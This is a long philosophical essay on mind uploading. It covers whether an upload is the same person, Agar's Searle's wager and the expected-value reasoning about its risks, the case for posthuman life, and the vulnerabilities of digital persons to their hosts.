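1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
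3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise seems right because BioDave still has Dave's body and brain, and being scanned is no reason to think he has stopped being Dave. DigiDave can't be Dave as well, since he would then be the same person as BioDave, and the two are already having different experiences. The second premise seems right because technicians make DigiDave in the same way in both cases. Destroying Dave's brain doesn't change the computer, so it is hard to see how that could turn a copy into the original.

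In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. Chalmers presents it in two stages, which together run as follows:

1. After each month's replacement, the patient is the same person as the month before.
2. If that is true every month, the wholly silicon patient at the end is Dave.
3. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading, in which technicians replace his whole brain at once.
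4. So Dave survives instant destructive uploading as DigiDave.

Anyone who denies the first premise has to say that losing 1% of a brain can end a person's existence. The surgeons could then use smaller and smaller pieces, until the critic had to say that replacing a single neuron can kill. But our neurons die all the time, and we don't think we die with them. The second premise is the ordinary logical rule that if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

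The third depends on speeding up the operation. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, there seems to be no reason he couldn't survive it over hours, minutes, or seconds, and instant uploading is the limit of that process. In the slower versions he can stay awake throughout, with each moment of consciousness flowing into the next, and Chalmers regards that continuity as very strong evidence that a person has continued.

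So the two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether DigiDave is Dave, even though both are about the same man and the same destroyed brain. At least one of their premises must be false, although each looks reasonable on its own.

Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best option is to reject the third premise of the optimistic argument. In the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, and most people think the ship survives. If a shipyard instead built a duplicate from scratch, most would call it a new ship. Perhaps a person, too, can survive uploading only by going through intermediate stages, which instant uploading skips, in which old neurons and new devices work together in one functioning brain.

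This is probably the weakest premise in either argument, but rejecting it has an odd result. If the mixed stage saves Dave, and half a second of it is enough, it is hard to explain why that half-second should make the difference between life and death.

The pessimist can also object to gradual uploading. Thomas Hobbes imagined someone keeping the old planks from Theseus's ship and building a second ship from them. Suppose the surgeons likewise saved every piece of Dave's brain and reassembled the pieces after the last operation. A man with Dave's original brain would wake up and claim to be Dave. If he is, the patient with the silicon brain is not, even though nobody noticed Dave die during the 100 months.

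### What makes someone the same person

Whether an uploaded person survives depends on what it takes for a person to continue existing. On biological accounts, a person lasts as long as their living body does, or at least their brain, so destructive uploading kills them no matter how good the copy is.

On psychological accounts, you survive if a later person's memories, character and intentions grow out of yours in the right way. *From Carbon to Silicon*, a Caltech thesis, describes a case in which you are dying after a car crash and must choose between an upload and a dangerous transplant of your brain into a new body. Its author chooses the upload because it preserves psychological continuity. Someone who held the biological account would choose the transplant, however unlikely it was to succeed, because on that account you could not survive as an upload.

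A psychological account also requires the emulation to be accurate enough to capture the person's memories. A generic model of a human brain, like Eon's generic model of a fly's, would not preserve anyone because it would have no particular person's memories. The body might matter too. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* discusses whether an emulation needs a copy of the person's own body or only an adequate one, since some learned abilities may depend on a particular body. For example, an uploaded pianist might find that her skill doesn't fit her new hands. The report also gives the reply that long-term memory and personality are stored in the brain, while the rest of the body mostly affects passing states such as mood. On that view, the pianist would still be the same person and could practise with her new hands.

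On closest-continuer accounts, you survive as whichever later being is most closely related to you, provided that the relation is close enough. If BioDave still exists after the upload, he is the closest continuer and DigiDave is a copy. If technicians have destroyed the brain, DigiDave is the closest continuer, so he is Dave. This view implies that the second premise of the pessimistic argument is false, but also that your survival depends on what happens to somebody else.

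A few philosophers think that identity depends on a further fact, such as having a particular soul, beyond anything biological or psychological. If they are right, two uploads could be alike in every way that science can measure even though only one of them was you.

Philosophers have not agreed on any of these accounts. Chalmers reports that among 931 philosophers in 2009, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological account, 17% a biological one and 12% a further-fact one. He also reports that 38% favoured survival and 31% death in the case of a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In 2020, 54% of about 1,000 philosophers called uploading itself death and 27% called it survival. Views on the teletransporter that year were much more evenly divided, at 40% for death and 35% for survival. The teletransporter produces a living brain, so doubts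 about whether silicon can be conscious may explain part of the difference.

### One person, two uploads

Suppose Maya agrees to destructive uploading. The technicians destroy her brain as they scan it, then start two identical emulations at the same moment on computers in different cities. Both wake up remembering Maya's childhood and expecting to go home to her husband. Assume both are conscious.

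Two uploads of Maya are two people from the start. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) points out that separate systems with the same organisation are separate instances, just as two similar brains are not one person. Within minutes the uploads have different thoughts, and one could die while the other learns Greek. Maya can't be both of them, because then they would be the same person as each other.

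| Account | If the technicians start one upload | If they start two |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Maya dies | Maya dies |
| Psychological, with a rule that a person cannot branch | Maya survives | Maya dies |
| Closest continuer | Maya survives, if an upload is close enough to her | Maya dies, unless one upload is closer to her than the other |
| Further fact | Nobody can tell | At most one upload is Maya, and nobody can tell which |
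| Parfit | What matters in survival continues | What matters continues twice, though neither upload is Maya |

The psychological account needs a rule against branching because both uploads pass its ordinary test. But the rule has the bizarre result that Maya's survival depends on whether the second computer starts. If it fails to start, she survives as the first upload. If an engineer fixes the fault in time, she dies, although the first upload is no different.

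The closest-continuer account has the same problem, and small differences between the uploads make the problem worse. If the first emulation reproduced Maya's synapses slightly more accurately, it might count as Maya and the second as a copy. If the engineer started a better emulation a week later, we would have to decide whether the first had been Maya for that week or had never been Maya.

Derek Parfit thought such puzzles showed that we care about the wrong thing. In his best-known case, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body. If only one transplant succeeded, and the person who woke up had your memories and character, most of us would say that you had survived. Now suppose both succeed. You are related to each of the two people exactly as you would have been to a single survivor. If that relation is as good as ordinary survival, a second success can't make it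 as bad as death. But you can't be identical to two people, so identity is lost even though everything worth wanting is preserved.

On this view, what matters is the psychological relation itself, which Parfit called relation R. It consists of direct connections, such as remembering yesterday or carrying out last year's plan, and the overlapping chains they form over a lifetime. Maya has this relation to both uploads, so she has no more reason to dread the procedure than if the technicians had started only one. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) suggests, based on Parfit's position, that the fear of death might diminish if identity is not central to survival.

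Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to the pessimistic argument uses the same reasoning. Dave can survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either, so 'DigiDave is not strictly Dave' does not show that uploading is as bad as death.

Many people will not find this comforting. Maya may want to know what she will experience next, and Parfit can tell her only that one person will wake in each city with her memories. If she wants to be there herself, being told that something just as good will happen may not seem to answer her question. Parfit would reply that there is no deeper fact for her to worry about. His argument is strong against anyone who accepts a psychological account, but it has less force for someone who thinks that surviving means keeping the same living brain, at least in Maya's case, since neither upload has any of her brain.

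Parfit's view also doesn't make it harmless to delete one of the uploads. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, mentions the argument that if identity lies mainly in memories, creating and deleting branches might be permissible as long as the memories persist. That may be plausible in the first second, when the two are almost identical. After a month, each has friends and plans that the other lacks, and the one facing deletion would have the same reasons to object as an ordinary person.

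### What a transition would do to the people who took part

If uploads are conscious and people survive as them, a full transition could deliver what its advocates promise. If uploads are conscious but are new people, the transition would replace people with copies and do nothing for those who signed up. Parfit would regard this as much less bad than it sounds, provided the copies were faithful.

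If uploads are not conscious, a full transition is human extinction. It would not look like extinction, because the uploads would still tell jokes, argue about politics and say that the procedure had gone well.

Asking an upload whether the original person survived would not help answer the question. One respondent to the biostasis survey pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast for uploading would go on expressing enthusiasm whether or not the enthusiast had survived. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who are partly or fully uploaded and behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious or have survived. He may well be right about what people will believe, but their belief would not show that the uploaded people had survived.

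The method of uploading also matters. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and says he would be happy to choose it if his biological brain were falling behind. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading too, but would hesitate before doing it. Both scanning methods whose costs djbinder could estimate destroy the brain, and nobody has a practical way to replace living neurons one at a time. If uploading arrives, the first version available will therefore probably be destructive, which is harder to defend as survival.

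Even a person who survives uploading could later lose what matters in survival. An upload would have to keep altering itself to keep up with AI. Chalmers thinks a person could survive a complete overhaul of their mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. On Parfit's view, that continuity might hold, but the direct psychological connections to the original person would weaken with every change. After enough changes, the upload might share few of Maya's memories and none of her aims, so she would have less reason to care about its future.

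## Whether it is rational to take the risk of uploading

People who could upload would probably have to choose before anyone knew whether uploads are conscious or are the same people as the originals. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) that uploading would be irrational even for someone who is fairly confident that it works.

### Searle's wager

Agar names his argument after the philosopher John Searle, who held that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. He models it on Pascal's wager, the argument that even a doubter should try to believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Agar contrasts Searle with Kurzweil, who expects uploads to be conscious and vastly more intelligent than we are.

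| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you, and it is conscious | Searle is right: the upload has no conscious thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, with any enhancements that leave your brain intact, but miss the larger ones | You live, with the same enhancements, and escape death |
| You upload, and the procedure destroys your brain | You live longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | You die, and an unconscious machine takes your place |

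The table has no column for an upload that is conscious but is somebody else. Unless Parfit is right about what matters in survival, that outcome would also be a failure for the person who chose to upload, so the chance of failure is higher than the chance that Searle is right.

Refusing to upload is safe in either case, but it could still be the wrong choice if it meant giving up something enormous. Agar argues that it wouldn't. He expects medicine to advance faster than uploading, and borrows the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new therapies add years to people's lives faster than people live them. Agar doesn't claim that de Grey's forecasts are right, only that uploading is harder, because it requires understanding the brain completely and converting everything relevant in it into computation. People who can upload will therefore probably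 have very long, healthy lives to lose. He accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness that medicine couldn't treat.

Agar also thinks the extra benefits of uploading are worth less than they seem. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are $100,000 in both cases, because the first million buys much of what they want. Modest enhancements would likewise let people live longer, avoid disease and learn languages easily, and few of us have desires that only a vast intelligence could satisfy. He concludes that if you give Searle a 20% chance of being right, or even less, you shouldn't upload.

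### How much risk is too much

Agar sometimes writes as though any chance of death is enough to make uploading irrational. If reasonable people can disagree about whether computers think, he says, the chance that they cannot is above zero, and "This is all that the Wager requires." In *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy (2011) replied that a rule against doing anything that might kill us would forbid far too much, including crossing the road. As John Danaher explains in an account of the debate for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, it would also forbid the brain implants that Agar recommends as a safer alternative to uploading. Agar assumes that surgeons can replace one part of the brain without disturbing the rest, and if he is wrong, the implants might end consciousness too.

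Levy refutes the sentence he attacks, but Agar also writes in the same paper that a tiny probability wouldn't be enough, because the stakes are finite. We can use a little algebra to work out how large the probability has to be.

Let B be the value to you of staying biological and D the value of a successful upload, and suppose a failed upload is worth nothing. If the chance of failure is q, uploading has an expected value of (1 − q)D, while refusing is worth B whoever is right. Uploading has the higher expected value when (1 − q)D is greater than B, or when q is less than 1 − B/D.

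| Situation | B | D | Uploading pays if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, but will age and die as people do now | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Has medicine that provides most of what an upload would | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Has weeks to live | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Agar's 20% therefore deters only people for whom staying biological is worth at least 800, or four-fifths as much as a successful upload.

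In his blog post *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), Danaher pointed out that Agar had no figures for such a calculation. He took Agar to rely instead on the claims that death is much worse than living and that a successful upload is not much better than a biological life. Danaher wasn't sure that these claims always make refusal the better choice, and they don't. If death is worth 0, a biological life (B) 900 and a successful upload (D) 1,000, both claims are plausible, yet uploading with a 1% chance of failure is worth 990. Refusal is better whatever the chance of failure only if D is no greater than B.

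The formula also assumes that death is the worst outcome. A conscious upload that was badly damaged, or controlled by someone cruel, might be worse off than dead. If failure has a value of −F, uploading is worth the risk when q is less than (D − B)/(D + F). With B at 100, D at 1,000 and F at 1,000, the threshold falls from 90% to 45%.

Agar defended his estimate of the risk in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar relied on epistemic modesty, the principle that you should take seriously the possibility that people who disagree with you are right if they know as much as you do and have no ulterior motive. He also imagined an all-knowing being who offers you a bet on your main philosophical beliefs. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that physicalism, the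 view that everything is physical, is true, but he wouldn't bet his life on it.

Danaher objects that the bet merely restates the wager. We also learn very little about the odds from the bet, because the prize is so small. If your life is worth 1,000 and your life plus the prize is worth 1,001, accepting is rational only if the chance of being wrong is below about 0.1%. Someone who was 99% sure of physicalism would be right to refuse the bet but might still be right to upload.

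The principle of modesty is more persuasive. More than half of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 said uploading is death. That share isn't the probability that uploading kills, but it is hard to reconcile with a risk close to zero. Levy thinks death is less likely than Agar does, but according to Danaher, part of Levy's case relies on a modified biological account of identity. Like Agar, Danaher can't see how that would help.

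### What refusing would be worth

Two people could agree on every question about consciousness and still rationally make opposite choices. Someone who thinks uploading has a 50% chance of killing her might accept because she will otherwise be dead within months, while someone who puts the chance at 15% might refuse because medicine has already given him most of what an upload would have. The dispute between Agar and Levy therefore depends as much on what a person would gain by uploading as on metaphysics.

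Levy accuses Agar of weighing the benefits and risks from different points in time, as Danaher explains in another article for the institute. Agar judges what people could lose from the perspective of future people with centuries of healthy life ahead of them, but judges what they could gain from the perspective of someone alive now, to whom centuries already sound like plenty. In Levy's example, most people would take a certain £1 million over a 1% chance of £150 million, but a multi-millionaire might prefer the gamble. Similarly, people used to radical enhancement might want much more of it.

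That may be true of their desires, but the comparison leaves out what the loser keeps. A multi-millionaire who loses the gamble is still a multi-millionaire, whereas someone whose upload fails loses the centuries they could already expect to live. Better medicine increases B, so the threshold falls unless D rises at least in proportion.

Whether people will have such medicine is uncertain. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, quoted in a LessWrong post about *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, called Agar's reliance on it "curiously techno-optimistic". Danaher is puzzled that Agar needs only the claim that life extension is *likely* to come first. If it hasn't come by the time a dying woman has to choose, it doesn't help her that it was once likely. He suggests that Agar might want her to take a treatment that extends her life a little and hope for a better one, but a few more months might not be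 worth giving up the chance of an upload.

An AI that could work out how to emulate a human brain would presumably also greatly advance medicine. But researchers may need years to show that a treatment slows ageing, so an 85-year-old might still be offered an upload first.

Agar's table also leaves out the option of uploading later. Take a healthy young woman for whom B is 100, D is 1,000 and the chance of failure is 20%. Uploading now is worth 800 to her, compared with 100 for never uploading. If she lives out most of her biological life and then uploads, she gets roughly 100 plus 800 times her chance of surviving until the procedure. Waiting is better as long as her chance of dying first is below one in eight, and by then people may know more about the risk. Healthy people therefore have a reason to delay uploading even when the wager gives them no reason to refuse it. That reason is weaker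 if waiting has other disadvantages, for example if people who wait lose jobs or influence to those who don't.

D and the chance of failure, q, may not be independent either. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only on an intuitive view of identity, while the usual reason for thinking it possible makes sense only on a revisionary view. If so, anyone who adopts the revisionary view to lower q may have to lower D as well.

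### When everyone takes the same gamble

Agar and Levy discuss one person's decision about whether to upload. A full transition would extend that decision to everybody, which changes the gamble even if the odds stay the same.

Suppose all 8 billion people upload, with a 20% chance of failure. If each upload succeeded or failed separately, as surgical operations mostly do, about 1.6 billion people would die and 6.4 billion would survive. But if the risk is that computers can't have experiences, all the uploads would succeed or fail together, with an 80% chance that everyone survives and a 20% chance that nobody does. The expected number of survivors is 6.4 billion in both cases, but the second could leave no conscious humans.

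Bostrom warned of a similar outcome with a different cause in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 18*, he argued that artificial minds might lose consciousness in the long run if having experiences wasn't the most effective way to earn wages. If such minds replaced humans, the result might be an advanced civilisation "with nobody there to benefit", which Bostrom compared to a Disneyland with no children. A failed transition could produce such a world, with factories, universities and concerts, much sooner.

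A successful upload wouldn't permanently remove the risk of losing whatever matters. The blog post *ems evolve* (2017), about the evolution of emulated minds, points out that the loss could happen either in the upload itself or later, if some process of optimisation removed what matters from a future generation.

A partial transition would protect against the immediate danger. The table shows average values per person. It keeps B at 100, D at 1,000 and the risk at 20%, and assumes that all the uploads succeed or fail together.

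| Who uploads | If uploads are conscious | If they are not | Expected value | Chance that uploading leaves no conscious humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 20% |
| 99% | 991 | 1 | 793 | 0 |
| Half | 550 | 50 | 450 | 0 |
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If half of humanity stays behind, the expected value falls from 800 to 450, which is a large loss to accept as insurance. If only 1% stay behind, or 80 million people, it falls by just 7, and there is no longer a chance that nobody is left. This does almost nothing for the 99%, who would still die if uploading failed. Leaving 1% behind is therefore worthwhile only if the end of all human experience would be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. On these numbers, that extra loss would have to be worth more than 35 for each person alive (7 divided by the 20% chance that uploading fails), which is small compared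 with the 1,000 at stake for each of them.

When biological life is nearly as good as digital life, keeping some people biological as a hedge does not lower expected value. With B at 900, the expected value is 800 if everyone uploads, 850 if half do and 900 if nobody does. Expected value is always highest when either everyone uploads or nobody does, so a mixed population needs some other justification, such as a special concern to avoid extinction.

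People who stay biological would also have to survive to serve as insurance against uploads being unconscious. Agar sees little chance of a stable settlement between biological humans, whose abilities would grow slowly if at all, and uploads whose abilities kept increasing. Even unconscious uploads could compete with a biological minority for land and energy, and the minority might lose.

Natural selection poses a further threat. Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, compares Mary, who thinks she would survive as an upload and makes many backups, with Bob, who doesn't and makes none. Mary's copies behave as though they share her belief, so they make more copies, while Bob has only one body in one place. Uploads like Mary's will therefore tend to multiply, whether or not any of them is conscious or is the same person as Mary.

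Selection could also favour uploads that preserve less of the person. Mandik cites one estimate that a brain contains 10^15 bits of information and another that a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, is enough to record a person's mannerisms, memories and values. Someone who accepted the second estimate could store 125 copies in the space that one copy would need under the first. Copies that left out more of the original would take fewer resources to make and would still say that they had survived.

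Yet a wholly biological humanity would also be taking a risk. Mandik describes Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which radiation from colliding neutron stars is about to reach Earth. Digital people offer to upload the biological humans, who refuse because they don't think they would survive the procedure, and the radiation kills them. A mixed population would protect against both risks, since biological people would remain if uploads turned out to be unconscious, and uploads might survive a disaster that killed everything biological.

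### What could lower the risk

Doctors usually test a new treatment on a few volunteers and offer it more widely if the volunteers do well. With uploading, the volunteers' reports would not help us judge whether the procedure had worked, because an upload would report success whether or not it was conscious. If we thought the chance of failure was 20% beforehand, we should still think so after hearing from a million uploads.

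Trials could therefore make a full transition more dangerous by making people more willing to upload while providing no evidence about the main risk. Fewer and fewer people might refuse, until nobody was left as a hedge against that risk.

Replacing the brain one part at a time wouldn't settle whether an upload would be conscious either. Agar imagines surgeons replacing the circuits that do arithmetic with an implant, then asking the patient whether multiplying 5 by 5 feels any different. She might notice no change, because she was only aware of the answer and perhaps a few intermediate steps, and an unconscious implant could supply those.

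Tests could still catch ordinary technical faults. If an emulation had lost its memories, couldn't learn or had a different temperament, its family would notice, and engineers could improve the method. Fixing such faults would reduce one part of the risk, perhaps to almost nothing, but it wouldn't reduce the chance that a flawless emulation has no experiences because, as Seth puts it, consciousness is not primarily about what a system does.

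A better theory of consciousness might change the estimated risk that an upload would not be conscious. Researchers can study how changes in living brains affect what people report, and so learn which physical processes accompany experience. If these processes always included something that digital computers lack, the estimated risk should rise. If only the pattern of signals ever seemed to matter, the estimate should fall, though not to zero. Every subject would have had a living brain, so the research could not rule out that experience requires one.

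Agar allows that far more intelligent minds might work out whether computers can be conscious, but he expects people to face the choice before such minds exist, because in Kurzweil's account uploading is how people become that intelligent. If superintelligent AI arrives while everyone is still biological, people could ask it before deciding whether to upload. They would need to follow its reasoning, however, because an AI's word that computers are conscious would be no better evidence than an upload's.

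The risk also depends on how uploading is done. Agar applies his wager to both gradual replacement and a single scan, but Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that it can be rational to think we would survive gradual replacement but not a single scan. If consciousness depends on the physical design of a computer, running uploads on several kinds of machine would make it less likely that none of them were conscious.

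Nondestructive uploading would avoid the risk of immediate death, although Agar warns that the copies might come to dominate the originals. It would also do less for the people who chose it, because they would still grow old in their own bodies unless medicine could prevent aging. If they had no biological children, the danger of a world without conscious humans would return when the last of them died.

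## Whether a digital life would be better for the people who enter it

In the calculations about Searle's wager, an ordinary life had a value of 100 and a successful upload had a value of 1,000. Those values rest on the assumption that digital life would be much better than the life it replaced, which advocates still have to show. If uploads are conscious and people survive as them, whether they would be glad of it depends on what they could do and enjoy, and on who controlled the computers they lived on.

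### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom's essay on wanting to be a posthuman is about abilities and enjoyment. He sets aside cost, danger and the effects on society, and assumes that posthumans would live in a society that suits them as well as ours suits us. That is a large assumption for digital people, because they would live on computers that other people own.

He asks readers to imagine improving a little at a time. At first a bad knee heals, names come to mind when you need them, and you hear structure in music that you used to miss. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play in a jazz band and write a novel. By your 170th birthday you feel stronger than ever, speak a language that grew out of English but can express thoughts no present human could have, and play games with your friends that are more fun than anything you did in your first century.

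Bostrom's best evidence that people want this concerns health. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people answered the first question with what sounds wise, but treated the second more like a real choice. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. He trusts the old on this more than the young, because the old know what old age is like.

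Bostrom admits that he relies on casual observation for mental abilities. Gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music, and he guesses that this would be true even in solitary confinement, where improvement brings no money or fame. If he is right, further gains in ability don't matter less to people who already have a lot of it, whereas an extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper. That conflicts with Agar's claim that modest enhancements would give people most of what they want. But people who love music also practise more, so eagerness to improve may be what made the gifted musicians gifted, a possibility Bostrom allows in a footnote.

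He is least definite about emotion. Children can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and we may be in the same position with respect to feelings that no human brain can have. The range of lives open to posthumans is also much larger than ours, so it would be surprising if ours included all the best ones. That seems right, but the larger range would also include more terrible lives, and knowing that it is larger doesn't help anyone predict which kind they would get.

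To benefit from a better life, you also have to be the one who lives it. Bostrom imagines Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life but would gain nothing by turning into Haydn, because nothing of Bloggs would be left. Becoming posthuman could be different, since someone might keep their memories, aims and friends while their abilities grew. The case for this is clearest if the change adds abilities without removing old ones, happens slowly, has the person's free consent at each stage, and preserves most of their desires and relationships. Children change at least as much when they grow up, and we would think it a misfortune if they never did.

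### Where small steps can lead

A long series of welcome changes may lead to a life that the person who made the first change would have refused. Each change slightly alters the person's tastes, and the altered person decides whether to make the next one. Every decision can be right by the standards of the person who makes it, yet the first person may have no reason to want the last person's life. If each change left you with 95% of what you cared about before it, you might hardly notice any single change, but after fifty of them about 8% would remain.

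Your interests change even in the pleasant early part of Bostrom's story, so you are happy to stop spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football and to find new friends whose conversation now seems more significant. Your old friends may be less happy about this, and you might have been too if someone had described it to you in advance.

Uploading makes his conditions harder to meet. A destructive scan is one irreversible step. Later changes could be gradual, but an upload who had to keep up with AI would not be free to refuse them.

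The comparison with childhood is still a good reply to anyone who thinks great change is always a loss. An eight-year-old boy might be appalled to learn that he will one day prefer kissing to climbing trees, but he would be wrong to stay eight. However, he can ask the adults around him about growing up, while nobody can yet tell us what it is like to have become posthuman.

### Whether posthuman goods would be good for us

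In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar turned this worry into a principle. He accepts moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement, by which he means abilities that dramatically exceed Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. His reason is species-relativism, the claim that experiences and ways of life that one species is right to value may have no value for another. Danaher reconstructs the argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) roughly as follows:

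1. Humans should do what honours or promotes their values, and avoid what does not.
2. What members of one species rightly value may be worthless to members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may produce beings who are not human.
4. So it may produce beings whose lives lack value from a human point of view.
5. So humans should not pursue it.

The conclusion is much firmer than the "may" in the premises. Agar justifies it with the precautionary principle, which holds that even a small chance of a very bad outcome is reason enough to hold back. Philosophical Disquisitions gives Neil Manson's reply that this principle is only a template. Its user must specify how bad the outcome must be, how good the evidence must be, and what we should do about it. Agar would have to defend his choice of each.

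Species membership is also a poor criterion, because if descent makes someone human, a descendant who cared about nothing you care about would still be human.

Agar's best example comes from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless "pod people" who care most about converting everyone else. Agar thinks becoming a pod person would be a mistake, even though you would be satisfied with your life and glad of the change afterwards. Davies (2016) points out in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* that the same objection can apply without a change of species. A young radical might dread growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father, although ruthless capitalists are human. She wants to protect her own values, and the more they matter to her, the more reason she has to resist.

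Restated this way, the argument applies most strongly to people we love. Agar describes a woman who greatly increases her intelligence while her partner does not. The things they enjoyed together now bore her, and her affection comes to resemble an adult's for a child. If both enhance their intelligence, he expects their interests to diverge. Davies compares this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with a better one. For example, few people would leave a husband because they had found a better companion.

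Davies thinks this should make many of us hesitate over radical cognitive enhancement but can't support a general rule. Agar gives no good reason to expect that partners who enhance equally will drift apart. Some people care less about their relationships than about what they could become, and others don't like who they are. Davies also doubts that a longer life by itself would threaten our attachments in the same way.

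Agar makes a similar claim about activities such as chess. He argues that part of the game's value lies in playing it as a human does, and that a radically enhanced player might lose that value while winning more prizes. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replied that people brilliant enough to find our hardest problems boring could presumably find harder ones. Bostrom adds that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. These replies show that posthumans needn't be bored, but they don't address the concern of a man who plays chess because he plays it with his brother every Sunday.

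The strength of Agar's argument therefore depends on what each person has to lose. It could be decisive for someone with a happy marriage and old friends who will not upload, but it has little force for someone who is lonely or whose friends have all uploaded already.

### Choosing when the choice changes what you want

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that knowing your own values well may not be enough to decide whether to have certain experiences, because some teach you something you could not have learned any other way and also change what you care about. Her example is becoming a vampire. Friends who have done it tell you that it is wonderful and that you can't imagine it, but they are judging it by a vampire's values, which you don't have when you make the choice.

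A woman might value her current life at 100 and a posthuman one at 60 by her present tastes, but at 50 and 1,000 by the tastes she would acquire. Both pairs of figures could be accurate. An expected-value calculation like the one for Searle's wager requires a single figure for each outcome, but it doesn't determine which tastes she should use. She also can't really know the figure of 1,000 in advance. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life, and their new preferences, would be like.

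Blackford (2021) argues in *Destiny and Desire* that we may have to act on the desires we have now. Those desires usually include some openness to change, which is why people can sensibly emigrate or have children. According to Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014) in *Life in Over-abundance*, John Harris makes a similar point about a blind woman whose sight is restored. Seeing may change what she values, but her choice to have the operation is easy to understand. Blackford doubts that ordinary openness is enough for a change as large as radical enhancement, and recommends going slowly.

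Making the change gradually helps, because people can learn from each stage and stop. But whoever decides whether to stop has already been changed by the earlier stages. A digital person could instead send a copy to live the enhanced life for a year and report back. The copy's enthusiasm would be weak evidence, because the enhancement could have changed what the copy values. By then the copy would also be a different person, with its own wish to go on living.

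### Whether a very long life would become tedious

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams considered Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at 42 for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

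Williams thought her trouble was more than bad luck. He argued that we keep going because we have desires that give us a reason to live, such as finishing a book or seeing a daughter grow up. If your character stays the same forever, you will eventually exhaust those desires. If it keeps changing so that new desires arise, the person who has them may be too different from you for you to look forward to living that person's life.

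John Martin Fischer answered that not all pleasures run out. You may want to climb a particular mountain only once, to prove that you can, but people return all their lives to music, good meals, sex and the company of friends, and each time can be as good as the last if they leave a decent interval. As for change, Bostrom observes that if losing touch with your earlier self made a long life undesirable, it would also be undesirable for small children to grow up.

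Fischer seems right about lives of a few thousand years, but nobody can say much about lives of a few million. In practice, a long life needn't be compulsory. Bhattacharya and Simpson quote Harris as saying he would be happy to "sample a few million years and see how it goes".

Bhattacharya and Simpson also discuss Agar's opposite worry, that people who no longer age would be too afraid of accidents to enjoy themselves. Suppose a drive to the cinema has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing you. If you have 50 years left, the average loss is under three minutes of life. If you have 5,000 years left, it is more than four hours, and someone who weighed the risk this way might stay at home. They reply that people don't calculate like this. Young people have the most years to lose, yet they generally take more risks than old people. A digital person with a backup might have even less to fear,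 if she was content to survive as the backup.

### Life as software

A digital person is a program, so whoever controls the computer she runs on can do several things to her that nobody can do to a biological person, whose body works without anyone's permission.

- **Copying.** The host, meaning the person or company that runs her, can start a second version of her on another machine without asking or telling her.
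- **Pausing.** She notices nothing, but may wake to find that ten years have gone by and her children have grown up.
- **Editing.** An engineer who understood the emulation well enough could remove a memory, cheer her up or make her less inclined to argue.
- **Deletion.** This takes a moment and leaves no body.

A digital person would value the power to copy, pause or edit herself if she controlled it. A copy would be a backup, a pause could get her through a dull journey, and an edit might cure depression. Each of these powers is a threat if someone else holds it, and she depends on her host for more than a tenant does on a landlord. The host supplies everything she sees and hears, sets the speed at which she thinks, and may be able to read her thoughts. A tenant can complain or leave if the landlord cuts off the electricity, but a digital person would stop running and couldn't notice.

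### Wages in the age of em

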